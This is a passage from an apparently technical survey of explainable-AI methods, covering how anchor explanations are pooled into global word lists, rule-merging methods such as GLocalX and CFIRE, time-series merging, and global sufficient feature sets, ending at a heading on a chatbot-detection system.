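In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) derive which words the original method selects for simple models. They assume the default placeholders and replace the software's approximate search with a search over every possible set of words. They show that the sampling independently keeps or removes each word outside the anchor with equal probability, which makes it possible to calculate precision by hand for simple models.

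One of their models classifies a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the method correctly returns both words. Suppose "very" occurs $m$ times. If only "good" is fixed, the prediction fails only when all $m$ copies of "very" disappear, so precision is $1-2^{-m}$. Four copies give 0.9375, just below the threshold, and five give 0.969, above it. "Very" therefore drops out of the explanation when the writer uses it a fifth time, although the prediction depends on it as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues observed this in 100 runs of the public software, with some variation due to sampling.

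The same arithmetic applies to single-word anchors. "Good" fails the test in a review with four copies of "very" and passes in one with five, so its anchor frequency depends partly on how often people repeat a different word. This is probably rare in Mor and colleagues' data, because they kept only texts of up to 200 characters. Lopardo and colleagues found that words seldom occur more than three times per review in one set of restaurant reviews averaging 11 words.

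Another of their models classifies a review as positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". A review with all three words has two independent reasons for its label, but the method returns only "good", because that is the shortest sufficient condition. Single-word counting also selects only "good". If each word occurs once, "good" has a precision of 1, while "not" and "bad" have 0.75 each.

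Anchors can also contain words that the model ignores. An exhaustive search with exact precisions never selects such a word, but the public software sometimes does. Lopardo and colleagues gave a logistic model a coefficient of zero for "indie" and ran the software 100 times on one review. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors, though none of the four came up often. They attribute this to the approximate search. Testing words one at a time removes that search, but the precision is still estimated from samples, so a word near the threshold can pass by chance.

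For linear classifiers the theory is more reassuring. The method selects only words that favour the prediction, starting with those that have the largest product of coefficient and inverse document frequency, a weight that is higher for words found in fewer documents. To check this on the public software, Lopardo and colleagues compared the anchors of positive reviews with the words that the theory predicts. They measured the overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets:

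| Logistic model | Restaurant reviews | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Predictions with probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The overlap is much higher when the model's prediction is uncertain, because on easy reviews the software picks at random among many qualifying anchors. Neural networks showed broadly the same pattern when the researchers replaced the coefficient with the gradient, which measures the model's sensitivity to each word. In a small check on 50 restaurant reviews, they filled the gaps with words generated by BERT instead of placeholders, and the overlap was 0.83. The theory therefore seems to hold for more natural replacements, which are closer to those in the counting method.

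### Subtracting the background

The square root and the average from the LIME and GALE papers carry over to counts:

$$G_{\mathrm{sq}}=\sqrt{A^{+}(w,c)},\qquad G_{\mathrm{av}}=\frac{A^{+}(w,c)}{A^{+}(w,c)+A^{-}(w,c)}$$

The square root still favours common words, while the average favours rare ones. The third formula, which lowers the score of words spread over several classes, changes little here because, as Mor and colleagues found, a word usually serves as an anchor for at most one class.

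Their own score comes from a simple model of how the words in a class arise, with two probability distributions over words, $q$ for genuine anchors and $p$ for everything else. At a position that failed the anchor test, the word comes from $p$. At a position that passed, the word comes from $q$ with probability $\alpha$; otherwise the anchor is a false alarm and the word comes from $p$. The model ignores word order and grammar because its only purpose is to separate words typical of anchors from the background.

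The best $p$ and $q$ are those that make the observed counts most probable, which means maximising

$$\sum_w \Big[A^{+}(w,c)\,\log\big(\alpha\, q(w,c)+(1-\alpha)\,p(w,c)\big)+A^{-}(w,c)\,\log p(w,c)\Big]$$

Mor and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shortcut. Call the mixture inside the first logarithm $r$. The first term then depends only on $r$ and the second only on $p$, and a sum of this kind is largest when each distribution equals the observed shares. So $p$ is the word's share of all non-anchors, $r$ is its share of all anchors, and solving $r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)p$ for $q$ gives the score:

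$$\tilde q(w,c)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^{+}(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^{+}(w',c)}-\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)\cdot\frac{A^{-}(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^{-}(w',c)}$$

Their experiments use $\alpha=0.5$, which makes the score twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. The score is negative when the word's share of the anchors is less than half its share of the non-anchors. They add the same constant to every score and rescale to get probabilities, without changing the order.

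Setting $\alpha=0.5$ means assuming that half of all anchors are false alarms. One cannot confirm this from the counts, because every value of $\alpha$ that produces no negative scores fits them equally well.

Suppose the spam class contains 100 anchor occurrences and 9,900 non-anchor occurrences, including these:

| Word | $A^{+}$ | $A^{-}$ | Square root | Average | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
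| great | 20 | 30 | 4.47 | 0.40 | 2 × 0.20 − 0.003 = 0.397 |
| the | 10 | 1,980 | 3.16 | 0.005 | 2 × 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.00 |
| castle | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 × 0.01 − 0 = 0.02 |

The square root ranks "the" second, and the average ranks "castle" first based on a single occurrence. The probabilistic score puts "great" far ahead of both. It gives "the" a zero because "the" has no more anchors than the background would produce. If 50 of the 100 anchors are false alarms and "the" makes up a fifth of the background, ten of the false alarms should be "the", which matches the ten anchors it has.

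The subtraction barely changes the score of most words. "Great", for example, loses 0.003. Only very common words make up enough of the non-anchors to lose much, so the probabilistic score should rank words much as the square root does, but with the most common ones lower.

### The words on the lists

The published lists fit this expectation. For positive tweets about the coronavirus, the two scores give the same first eight words, from "hand" and "like" to "great", with only "safe" and "please" swapped. After that, the square root's list includes "19", "co", "corona", "store" and "grocery". Its other remaining words ("free", "support", "thanks", "well", "best", "positive") are in the same order as on the probabilistic list. "Corona" and "co", which is probably a fragment of shortened web links, rank more than 700 places lower under the probabilistic score.

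The average gives entirely different lists. These are the first six words for two of the review classes:

| Score | Toys and games, not spam | Home and kitchen, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it | great, love, best, excellent, perfect, loves |
| Square root | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to | great, love, best, good, and, my |
| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone | castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar, vibrant |

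"Narrower" may well be the correct explanation for the one or two reviews that contain it. In that sense, the list produced by averaging is made of accurate local explanations, but it gives an auditor almost no information about the other reviews.

The probabilistic list is easier to interpret. Without function words, its top entries for spam in the toy reviews include "great", "love" and "fun", and those for non-spam include "broke", "disappointed" and "waste". The classifier has apparently learned to associate praise with spam and complaints with genuine reviews. A few entries are still hard to understand from the list alone. For example, "thought" is on the non-spam list, and Mor and colleagues explain that reviewers typically use it to describe a product that disappointed them.

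### Scoring one shared list

To evaluate such lists, Mor and colleagues changed the deletion test that van der Linden and colleagues had used. Their version, AOPC-k, deletes only words on one shared list of $k$ words:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}^{k}(G,c)=\frac{1}{k+1}\ \underset{d\in S[c]}{\mathrm{avg}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\hat f(d,c)-\hat f(d^{(i)},c)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(d,c)$ is the model's probability for class $c$, and $d^{(i)}$ is the document without any occurrence of the first $i$ words on the list.

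The toy review has a spam probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.60 without "great" and to 0.50 without both "great" and "price". The shared list is "Christmas", "great", "price", and the review does not contain "Christmas". The three drops are therefore 0, 0.30 and 0.40, so the review contributes 0.70 / 4 = 0.175 to AOPC-k. AOPC-global deletes only the two listed words that the review contains, which gives 0.70 / 3 = 0.23. A listed word that is missing from a document therefore lowers the document's contribution to AOPC-k but does not affect its contribution to AOPC-global.

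The experiments covered four collections of short texts:

| Collection | Classes | Test documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the coronavirus | negative, neutral, positive | 12,500 |
| Tweets about *The Social Dilemma* | negative, neutral, positive | 3,000 |
| Amazon reviews of toys and games | spam, not spam | 11,000 |
| Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods | spam, not spam | 9,000 |

Mor and colleagues left out longer texts because each word matters less in them and they yield fewer anchors. They computed lists of 20 words from the test documents and repeated the runs with five random seeds. Their main results are for DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT, and the results for BERT and logistic regression were consistent with them.

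The probabilistic score consistently had the steepest initial curve. The square root and the entropy-weighted score did about as well overall, and the average did worst. These results are for short texts, in which single words can often determine the label.

The probabilistic score also beat a baseline that uses no explanations. This baseline takes the documents containing a word and scores the word by the share of them that the model assigns to the class. It has the same weakness for rare words as the average, because a word that occurs in only one document gets the highest possible score if the model assigns that document to the class. A baseline that also took frequency into account would have been a better test of whether the computationally intensive anchors add anything.

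Mor and colleagues acknowledge that their score shows no advantage over the square root on AOPC-k, and they defend it with the word lists instead. Yet if "the" and "to" had no effect on the model, replacing them in the lists with more influential words should raise AOPC-k at least a little. Either the gain is too small to notice, or some function words matter more to the classifier than they appear to. Deleting "not" or "but", for example, can easily change a review's meaning.

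### Why averaging went from best to worst

In the experiments by van der Linden and colleagues, averaging did best on the two-class task, while the square root barely beat random deletion. Here the square root is close to the best and averaging is the worst. The different metrics may explain much of this. AOPC-global tests whether a ranking puts the right words first within each document, while AOPC-k also requires the top-ranked words to occur in many documents.

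An invented example shows that the choice of metric alone can reverse the result. A model assigns 100 reviews to the spam class. All of them contain "the", which has no effect but counts as an anchor by mistake in 9. Forty contain "great", which is an anchor in 8 of them, and deleting it lowers the spam probability by 0.30. Twenty other reviews each contain a rare word that occurs in no other review. That word is an anchor there, and deleting it lowers the probability by 0.50. The remaining words have no effect, and both rankings put them last.

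The average ranks the twenty rare words first (1.00 each), then "great" (0.20) and "the" (0.09). The square root ranks "the" first (3.00), then "great" (2.83) and the rare words (1.00 each). With two deletions, the metrics come out as follows:

| Metric | Average | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC-global: each review loses its two highest-ranked words | 0.147 | 0.073 |
| AOPC-k: every review loses the same two listed words | 0.005 | 0.040 |

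With the average's ranking, AOPC-global first deletes the most influential word from each of the 60 reviews that have one. Under AOPC-k, the average lists two rare words, and deleting them affects only two reviews. The square root ranks "the" first, so the first deletion is wasted in both tests, but deleting the second word on its list affects 40 reviews.

This shows that the explanation could work, and the real lists support it, since few reviews can contain "kumar" or "tipping". But it remains an inference, because neither study did the test that would settle it, scoring the same rankings with both metrics. The studies also differ in their local explanations, which could have contributed in two ways.

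First, LIME gives some weight to every word in its explanation, so "the" can accumulate many small scores, while an occurrence with little effect usually adds nothing to an anchor count. This would help the square root. Second, yes-or-no answers produce ties. Every word that occurs once and is an anchor has an average of 1, so the top of the list is an arbitrary selection of such words. LIME weights would at least rank them by size. The change of metric probably explains most of the average's fall, but the change from weights to counts may explain as much of the square root's recovery as the change of metric does.

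AOPC-k is the better metric for an auditor checking whether a short printed list describes the model's behaviour on the corpus. AOPC-global is more relevant to someone who has one review and wants to know which of its words matter, but that person needs the full ranking because the top 20 words may not occur in the review.

### Adding listed words to other texts

Deleting words leaves gaps in the text, so Mor and colleagues also tried adding them. They wrote short sentences containing a top-ten word for one class, appended each sentence to every document with the opposite label, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. They then repeated the test with the word removed or replaced, for example changing "It is just a small item" to "It is just a usual item".

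| Class the word favours | Listed word | Substitute | Fall with listed word (%) | Fall with substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys, not spam | disappointed | unsatisfied | 32 | 2 |
| Toys, not spam | small | usual | 60 | 8 |
| Toys, spam | classic | board | 52 | 0 |
| Toys, spam | love | animals | 44 | 6 |
| Coronavirus, positive | hand | none | 44 | 2 |
| Coronavirus, positive | support | back | 62 | 1 |
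| Coronavirus, negative | crisis | situation | 62 | 2 |
| Coronavirus, negative | crude | none | 57 | 7 |

The paper's text and column heading describe these numbers as falls in accuracy, as the table above does, but the caption describes them as the accuracy before and after the change. The caption cannot be right, because the sentences with "disappointed" and "small" were added to the same reviews. The accuracy before the change would therefore have to be the same for both, but the numbers are 32 and 60.

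The falls average about 52 with the listed words and 3.5 with the substitutes. This is strong evidence that the classifier reacts to these particular words rather than to the sentence's general meaning. "Hand sanitizers" pushes tweets towards the positive label but "sanitizers" hardly does, which looks like a pattern learned from the training data rather than a sign of positive sentiment.

The researchers wrote the eight sentences and chose the substitutes by hand, and some of the pairs are loosely matched, such as "love" and "animals". The test also doesn't favour the probabilistic score over the square root, because "small", "hand" and "support" are on both lists. A word that changes many predictions when added may not be the reason for a prediction where it already occurs. For example, removing "love" from a review that also contains "great", "wonderful" and "perfect" might not change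 the prediction.

### The cost of counting

Counting anchors means testing every word in every document, and each test requires running the model on many altered texts. Mor and colleagues sped this up with several changes.

The program works through the documents in order of the model's confidence and keeps a provisional list of the best words, which the user can read at any point. It skips any word whose score would be too low for the list even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors. This alone saves 30% to 40% of the running time. The program can also ignore function words and words that occur fewer than five times.

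The remaining changes reduce the computation needed for each anchor test. Reducing DistilBERT's suggestions from 500 to 50 per blank saved time and consistently improved the lists. Accepting lower statistical confidence that a word passes the precision threshold requires fewer samples, and in most cases it also improved the lists. The third change lowers the threshold, to no less than 0.55, for words that have often been anchors before. This change reduced quality the most.

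Mor and colleagues report that these techniques gave speed-ups of up to 30 times with very little loss of quality. The lists they produced shared around 80% of their words with the originals, though the overlap was sometimes lower for BERT and logistic regression.

The fast version's less careful tests can still produce good lists for the corpus because random errors tend to cancel out over many occurrences of a word. The individual anchors can be unreliable, though, because errors don't cancel out this way within a single review. With a threshold near 0.55, a word in a two-class task can count as an anchor even if the prediction stays the same only slightly more than half the time when other words change, which would explain the review poorly.

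Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) make a similar criticism in *MAnchors*. They point out that the faster method lowers the precision requirement and skips some explanations, and they conclude that it does not speed up the explanation of a single input. That conclusion is a little too strong, since fewer suggestions per blank would reduce the computation for any single explanation. Their own method keeps the precision threshold at 0.95 and saves time by reusing work from earlier inputs.

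When the program explains an input from scratch, it stores an early version of the anchor that has a precision of at least 0.8 and is still general enough to apply to many texts. When a new input is similar enough to a stored one, the program replaces each word in the stored anchor with the closest word in the new text. For example, the anchor "best" from "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" might become "nice" for "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". The program then adds words to the anchor until its precision reaches 0.95. If no stored input is similar enough, the program explains the new one from scratch with the ordinary algorithm.

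The savings were largest for expensive models:

| Model and text task | Original (seconds per input) | With reuse (seconds per input) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, film comments | 32.1 | 18.9 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3 (8B), film comments | 513.1 | 58.7 | 8.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SST-2 (sentiment) | 270.0 | 59.2 | 4.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, AG News (topics) | 259.3 | 89.0 | 2.91 |

For Llama, precision stayed nearly the same, coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the average anchor grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words. On SST-2, coverage fell by about a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13, although Yu and colleagues call the change modest. At the average speed for Llama, explaining 10,000 comments one after another would take almost seven days instead of 59, so pooling anchors is still slow even for a fairly small language model.

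Yu and colleagues do not pool their explanations, and counting their anchors would raise a new problem. Their anchors are sets of about five words, so a count for each word would include words that preserve the prediction only in combination. Reuse also links the explanations to one another. If a poorly chosen word enters the memory, the program may carry its nearest equivalents over to many similar inputs. The program removes words that contribute little before it extends an anchor, which should catch some of these mistakes. Any that remain would recur together, so averaging over more documents would not cancel them out.

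## Merging local rules into a global set

One way to build a global explanation is to keep each local explanation whole, as an if-then rule, and merge similar rules until few enough are left to read. Unlike a count of single words, a rule can represent a reason that needs several words together. Pedreschi (2018) proposed this "local-first" approach in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*. It suits tabular data such as loan applications, where every record has the same named features, so two rules about income refer to the same column.

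### How GLocalX merges rules

In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) start with one rule per record. They get the rules from LORE, the method described in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate artificial records similar to the original, has the model classify them, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The branch that contains the original record becomes its rule, for example "if the applicant is 25 or over, unemployed and asking for up to 10,000, then deny".

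GLocalX treats each rule as a set of one and repeatedly merges the two most similar sets. It measures similarity by coverage, as the number of records that both sets cover divided by the number that at least one covers:

$$\mathrm{sim}(E_i,E_j)=\frac{|\mathrm{cov}(E_i)\cap\mathrm{cov}(E_j)|}{|\mathrm{cov}(E_i)\cup\mathrm{cov}(E_j)|}$$

If one rule covers 40 applicants, another covers 50, and 30 applicants fall under both, the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. The measure does not depend on which features the rules mention. "Unemployed: deny" and "savings under 100: deny" can be very similar if mostly the same people meet both conditions, even though the reasons for denial differ.

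If two rules cover the same record and lead to the same outcome, GLocalX joins them. For a feature that both rules mention, the joined rule accepts any value that either accepted, plus the values in between if the two ranges don't overlap. It drops any feature that only one rule mentions. For example, "aged 50 or over and an office clerk: deny" and "aged 40 or over and asking for more than 5,000: deny" become "aged 40 or over: deny". The joined rule covers a 42-year-old manager who asks for 2,000, whom neither original rule covered.

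If the outcomes differ, GLocalX keeps the rule with the higher fidelity, meaning the one that agrees more often with the model, and cuts back the other. In the paper's example, the stronger rule denies unemployed applicants aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, and the weaker one accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the weaker rule covers only managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. Because GLocalX trims each feature separately, it can remove much more than the overlap. These two rules don't overlap at all, since nobody is both unemployed and a manager, yet the weaker rule no longer covers a 40-year-old manager who asks for 9,000.

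Setzu and colleagues deliberately accept some loss of accuracy. Strict logic would allow only rules that the existing ones already imply, and those are never broader, so the result would be as local as the original rules. To limit this loss, they check each merge with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit, measured here by fidelity, and penalises complexity, measured by average rule length. GLocalX keeps a merged set only if its BIC is no worse than that of the two unmerged sets together. Otherwise it tries the next most similar pair, and it stops when no pair passes or only one set is left. A final filter then discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

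To classify a record, the software applies the most accurate rule that covers it. If no rule covers it, the software predicts the majority class without an explanation. Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that the merged rules can explain a single decision less accurately than the original local rule.

### Six rules from 1,515

The printed example for GLocalX uses a random forest and data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, which agreed with the forest on 86% of held-out records. The researchers had set the filter to keep six rules. The rules' predictions differ from the forest's for about 91 of the 649 defendants in the test set. How good 86% is depends on how often the forest gives its more common answer, because a single rule that always predicted that answer would match the forest that often.

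Three of the six rules are narrower versions of others. For instance, one rule covers men under 45 with at least four prior offences, and another gives the same outcome for those men if the charge is also light. The narrower rules add no coverage, but they can still settle a conflict between rules because the most accurate rule takes precedence.

The rules are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the people they cover. Men under 45 with four or more prior offences count as non-reoffenders, and two of the three rules for reoffenders require fewer than four prior offences. Yet the defendants under the reoffender rules average 9.89 prior offences, against 2.75 for the other group. Some of the labels may have been swapped in print. None of the rules mentions race, so an auditor who read only the six rules would not notice that 70% of the defendants under the reoffender rules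 are African American, compared with 50% in the other group. The paper's text wrongly reports these two figures as reoffending rates of 70% for African Americans and 50% for Caucasians.

The obvious alternative to merging local rules is to train a readable model directly on the data. Setzu and colleagues trained three such models on the same records that LORE had explained: a full decision tree, a tree with at most four levels of splits, and a rule learner called CPAR. They report that GLocalX performs about as well as the best of these, and that it achieves both high fidelity and low complexity while the others achieve only one or the other. The shallow tree does compete with GLocalX on size, because four levels of two-way splits give at most 16 rules.

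Full trees can get very large. On census income data, one tree had 5,452 rules averaging 16.6 conditions each. That tree learned the true outcomes and was not imitating a black box, so its size shows why people want something smaller, but not how GLocalX compares with a surrogate. The same experiment also weakens the case for the black boxes, because the tree was more accurate than the black box in three of eight comparisons. On German credit data, the tree scored 0.896 with 68 rules and the random forest scored 0.753, although the test set had only 89 records.

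### The right label for a different reason

Setzu and colleagues evaluate their rules by fidelity, accuracy, number of rules and rule length. None of these measures shows whether the rule that applies to a defendant gives the same reason as the local rule it replaced. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CFIRE*, using a different merging method.

CFIRE starts from attributions, keeping for each record the features that receive more than 1% of the total. It then looks for sets of features that are often important together for the same class. For each set, it draws the smallest box around the records that share it, such as "age 30 to 45 and income 20,000 to 35,000". If the box also contains records from another class, a decision tree splits it into smaller boxes. Finally, CFIRE greedily selects a few boxes that together cover the class. Unlike GLocalX's join, CFIRE never extends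 a rule beyond the range of the records it was built from.

Müller and colleagues explained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets, 700 in all. They compared CFIRE with anchors and other methods, but not with GLocalX. In 13 cases CFIRE failed to produce rules for every class with better-than-chance precision. A greedy selection of the same number of anchors failed in 564 cases. With no limit on the number of anchors, the failures fell to 65, but the rule sets were 2.2 times as large on average.

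They then compared the merged rules on new records with explanations from three local methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from an average input to the actual one. When a rule gave the same label as the network, they calculated the share of the rule's features that the local explanation also marked as important. F1 in the table combines how often the rules are right with how many records they cover.

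| Data | Local method | F1 | Number of boxes | Agreement with local explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 9 features | KernelSHAP | 0.97 | 15.7 | 0.87 |
| | LIME | 0.95 | 10.0 | 0.35 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| Spam e-mail, 57 features | KernelSHAP | 0.83 | 16.1 | 0.73 |
| | LIME | 0.83 | 8.8 | 0.47 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 4.9 | 0.99 |

On the breast cancer data, the rules built from LIME reproduce the network's labels almost perfectly. But about two-thirds of the features they include for a given patient are ones that LIME rated unimportant for that patient. This can happen because a box around one group of patients also contains others whose values fall in the same range but whose local explanations include different features. The rule also matches the network's label for these patients, so the mismatch doesn't lower fidelity.

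High agreement is less informative than low agreement. With a threshold of only 1%, a local method that marks nearly every feature as important will agree with almost any rule.

The choice of local method also changes the merged rules. For one network that predicts whether people will give blood, the rules from LIME use a recent donation as a sign that someone will donate again, while the rules from integrated gradients use the time since the last donation only to identify people who won't. Both sets have an F1 of about 0.90, so an auditor could not use F1 to choose between them.

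*From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) reports similar disagreement on text. Agiollo and colleagues pooled the word scores of seven local methods on nine datasets. The pooled scores correlated only weakly, although the researchers had expected them to converge because all seven methods were explaining the same model. Their own method, GELPE, still produced short logic programs, which they report had high fidelity to the language model. GELPE takes the most relevant words according to one local method, records which of them occur in each text, and fits a decision tree to the language model's outputs. Each branch becomes a logical rule, such as "if 'refund' occurs and 'love' does not, then not spam".

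In GELPE, the local explanations supply only the vocabulary, and the tree learns the rules from the model's outputs. If the vocabulary left out decisive words, fidelity would fall. But several vocabularies may give equally high fidelity, so high fidelity is weak evidence that the local method picked the words the model relies on.

### Merging events in time series

Time series have no fixed columns to match. One heartbeat may peak slightly earlier than another, so a method has to determine whether the two peaks count as the same event before pooling them. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) does this by clustering.

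L2GTX starts with a local method that alters random segments of each time series and records the events (rises, falls, peaks and troughs) in the altered versions. The local method groups similar events and fits a linear model that gives each group an importance score. L2GTX then merges the groups across series, separately for each type of event, starting with those whose centres are closest. The user limits the merging by choosing a percentile of the merge distances. At the 25th percentile a quarter of the possible merges go ahead, and at the 95th nearly all do.

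L2GTX selects series by applying LIME's submodular pick to the merged groups instead of words. It summarises the events in each group by their mean and standard deviation, so a class summary might list "a peak at time 90 ± 4 with height 2.1 ± 0.3".

Mekonnen and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with two neural networks, a convolutional network (FCN) and a version with an added recurrent part (LSTM-FCN). Their measure of global faithfulness barely changed with the merge percentile. Four of the twelve combinations show the pattern:

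| Data and network | 25 | 50 | 75 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, FCN | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| Coffee beans, FCN | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.678 |
| Hand gestures, LSTM-FCN | 0.617 | 0.619 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Artificial shapes, LSTM-FCN | 0.519 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.502 |

They conclude that L2GTX compresses the explanations without losing faithfulness. The definition of the measure doesn't support this:

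$$\mathrm{GF}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}R^2(x)$$

$S$ is the set of selected series, and $R^2(x)$ is the share of the variation in the network's output around series $x$ that the series' own local model reproduces. The measure averages this fit over each class. It uses the local models from before the merge, and the merged summary does not appear in the formula. Merging can affect the score only by changing which series the method selects, and it could change little here because the researchers sampled 15 or 30 series per class and set the number to select to the same figure. The scores would probably have been just as stable if merging had destroyed useful information.

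A direct test would flatten an event from the class summary in one series and check whether the network's output changes. This test matters because averages can describe events that never happen. If half the peaks in a merged group occur at time 20 and half at time 60, the summary will give "a peak at time 40 ± 20", even though no series has a peak at 40. Such mixtures become more likely as the percentile rises and the groups get broader.

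### One set of features for a whole population

A simpler kind of global explanation lists only features, without conditions or outcomes. It might state that a lender's decisions depend mainly on income and debt. This simplicity makes it possible to define exactly how well the explanation fits one person and how well it fits everyone. The fit to one person is the local relevance introduced earlier, the chance that someone with the same values for the features in $K$ gets the same decision. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* defines global relevance as its average over all applicants:

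$$R(K)=E_{x\sim D}\Big[\Pr_{z\sim D}\big[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_K=x_K\big]\Big]$$

Suppose that in a sample of 100 loan applicants, income and debt have a local relevance of 0.98 for 90 applicants and 0.50 for the other 10. The global relevance is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.932. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a set a global δ-sufficient reason if its average relevance is at least δ, so income and debt qualify for δ = 0.93. But they don't explain the predictions for the other 10 applicants, because only half of the people with the same income and debt as one of them get the same result.

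The 0.98 also leaves out exceptions. If the lender approves 98% of people with a certain income and debt, local relevance is 0.98 for those it approves and 0.02 for those it rejects. This sample contains no such rejected applicants, though a sample like it would typically have about two. Those applicants have the most reason to ask for an explanation, and their income and debt suggest approval even though the lender rejected them.

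A high average relevance limits how many people the set can fail. An average of 0.932 is 0.068 short of 1, and each person with a relevance of 0.50 or less is at least 0.50 short. So at most 0.068 / 0.50 = 13.6% of the population can have a relevance that low, though the average can't be used to identify them.

A strict global sufficient reason avoids the problem by allowing no exceptions. If $S$ is such a set, then

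$$f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }z$$

That is, anyone can keep their own values for the features in $S$, replace all their other values with any other person's, and still get the same decision. Every applicant, including the ten, then has a local relevance of 1.

The drawback of a strict set is its size. Bassan and colleagues cite an earlier proof that exactly one strict set is minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it would suffice, and that it consists of every feature that can ever change the decision. A postcode that changes the decision for only one combination of values in a million still belongs in the set. In practice the set often explains very little because it includes nearly all the features.

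Relaxing the threshold allows smaller sets, but the minimal set is no longer guaranteed to be unique. Bassan and colleagues prove that for some models with $n$ features, the number of minimal sets grows in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt n$, almost as fast as the number of all possible sets. Two auditors could therefore report different but equally correct minimal sets for the same model.

### When such a set can be found efficiently

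Global sets are easier to find than local ones because adding a feature to $K$ never lowers global relevance, though it can lower local relevance. Suppose a lender approves all of the older half of its high-income applicants and 80% of the younger half, or 90% overall. For an approved young applicant, adding age to a set containing only income lowers local relevance from 0.90 to 0.80. Averaged over all high-income applicants, it raises relevance from 0.82 to 0.84.

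This property allows a simple algorithm that starts with all the features, repeatedly removes the one that matters least, and stops when any further removal would take relevance below the threshold. The result is always minimal for global relevance, because removing more features can't bring relevance back up. Local relevance can rise again as more features are removed, so the algorithm may stop too early and return a larger set than necessary.

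Bassan and colleagues use this to prove that a minimal global set can be found in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. The result holds for decision trees if the features are independent. It also holds for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks, if a fixed dataset is used in place of the population. The corresponding local problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

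Finding the smallest set is harder, because a minimal set may not have the fewest features. The greedy algorithm, which adds one feature at a time, has a constant-factor guarantee for global sets only when the dataset is fixed and the features are independent. For single predictions, no such guarantee is possible unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one record. The global search is easier because its target is an average, which is also why its result can leave the ten applicants without an explanation.

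*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* objects to using a fixed dataset. With many features, a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the chosen set may miss interactions that show up elsewhere. The paper instead allows every combination of values and assumes that features are independent. It writes the classifier, with outputs of −1 and +1, as a sum of terms that each involve certain features. The squared coefficients of all the terms add up to 1. If $W_K$ is the part of that total from terms that involve only features in $K$, then

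$$R(K)=\frac{1+W_K}{2}$$

A relevance of 0.932 corresponds to $W_K$ = 0.864. The algorithm queries the model to estimate the large coefficients, discards features that contribute little, and tries every set of up to $k$ remaining features. Its running time grows steeply with $k$, with the number of values per feature and with the required accuracy, but only polynomially with the total number of features.

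The new algorithm has an advantage over greedy selection when features matter only in combination. In one artificial test, a group of features jointly determined the label but gave no information individually, while one other feature helped a little on its own. In 28 of 30 runs that allowed at least three features, greedy selection picked the single helpful feature and then stopped, because no other feature improved the result by itself. The new algorithm found the full set in all 40 of its runs.

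On nine real datasets, the difference was much smaller. The new algorithm found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs. Greedy selection found it in 211, but never fell short by more than 0.018. On the five datasets with published timings, the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes to find a set of five features, while greedy selection took less than a second. The formal guarantee was also loose in these runs, ensuring only a relevance within 0.35 of the best on a scale that runs from 0.5 to 1 for two classes.

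The best sets of three yes-or-no features had a relevance of 0.862 for a model trained on the COMPAS data and 0.753 for one trained on the German credit data. For comparison, if a model approves 70% of applicants, an empty set has a relevance of 0.58. By the same arithmetic as before, at most 28% of people in the COMPAS case and 49% in the credit case could have a local relevance of 0.50 or less, and the true shares may be much lower.

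The three features in the COMPAS set are whether the defendant is over 31, is under 25, and has more than two prior offences. Because the method assumes that the two age features are independent, its average includes the model's decisions about people who are both over 31 and under 25.

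## Grouping by dialogue act: the EMMM chatbot detector

Chat messages are harder to pool than loan records because they have no shared columns, but customers who want a hotel room tend to do the same few things, such as naming an area or asking for a price. Yuan and colleagues use these actions, called dialogue acts, to decide which local explanations to group together. Their system, EMMM, detects when a customer in a service chat is really a language model and explains each verdict to the operator.

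### The operator's problem

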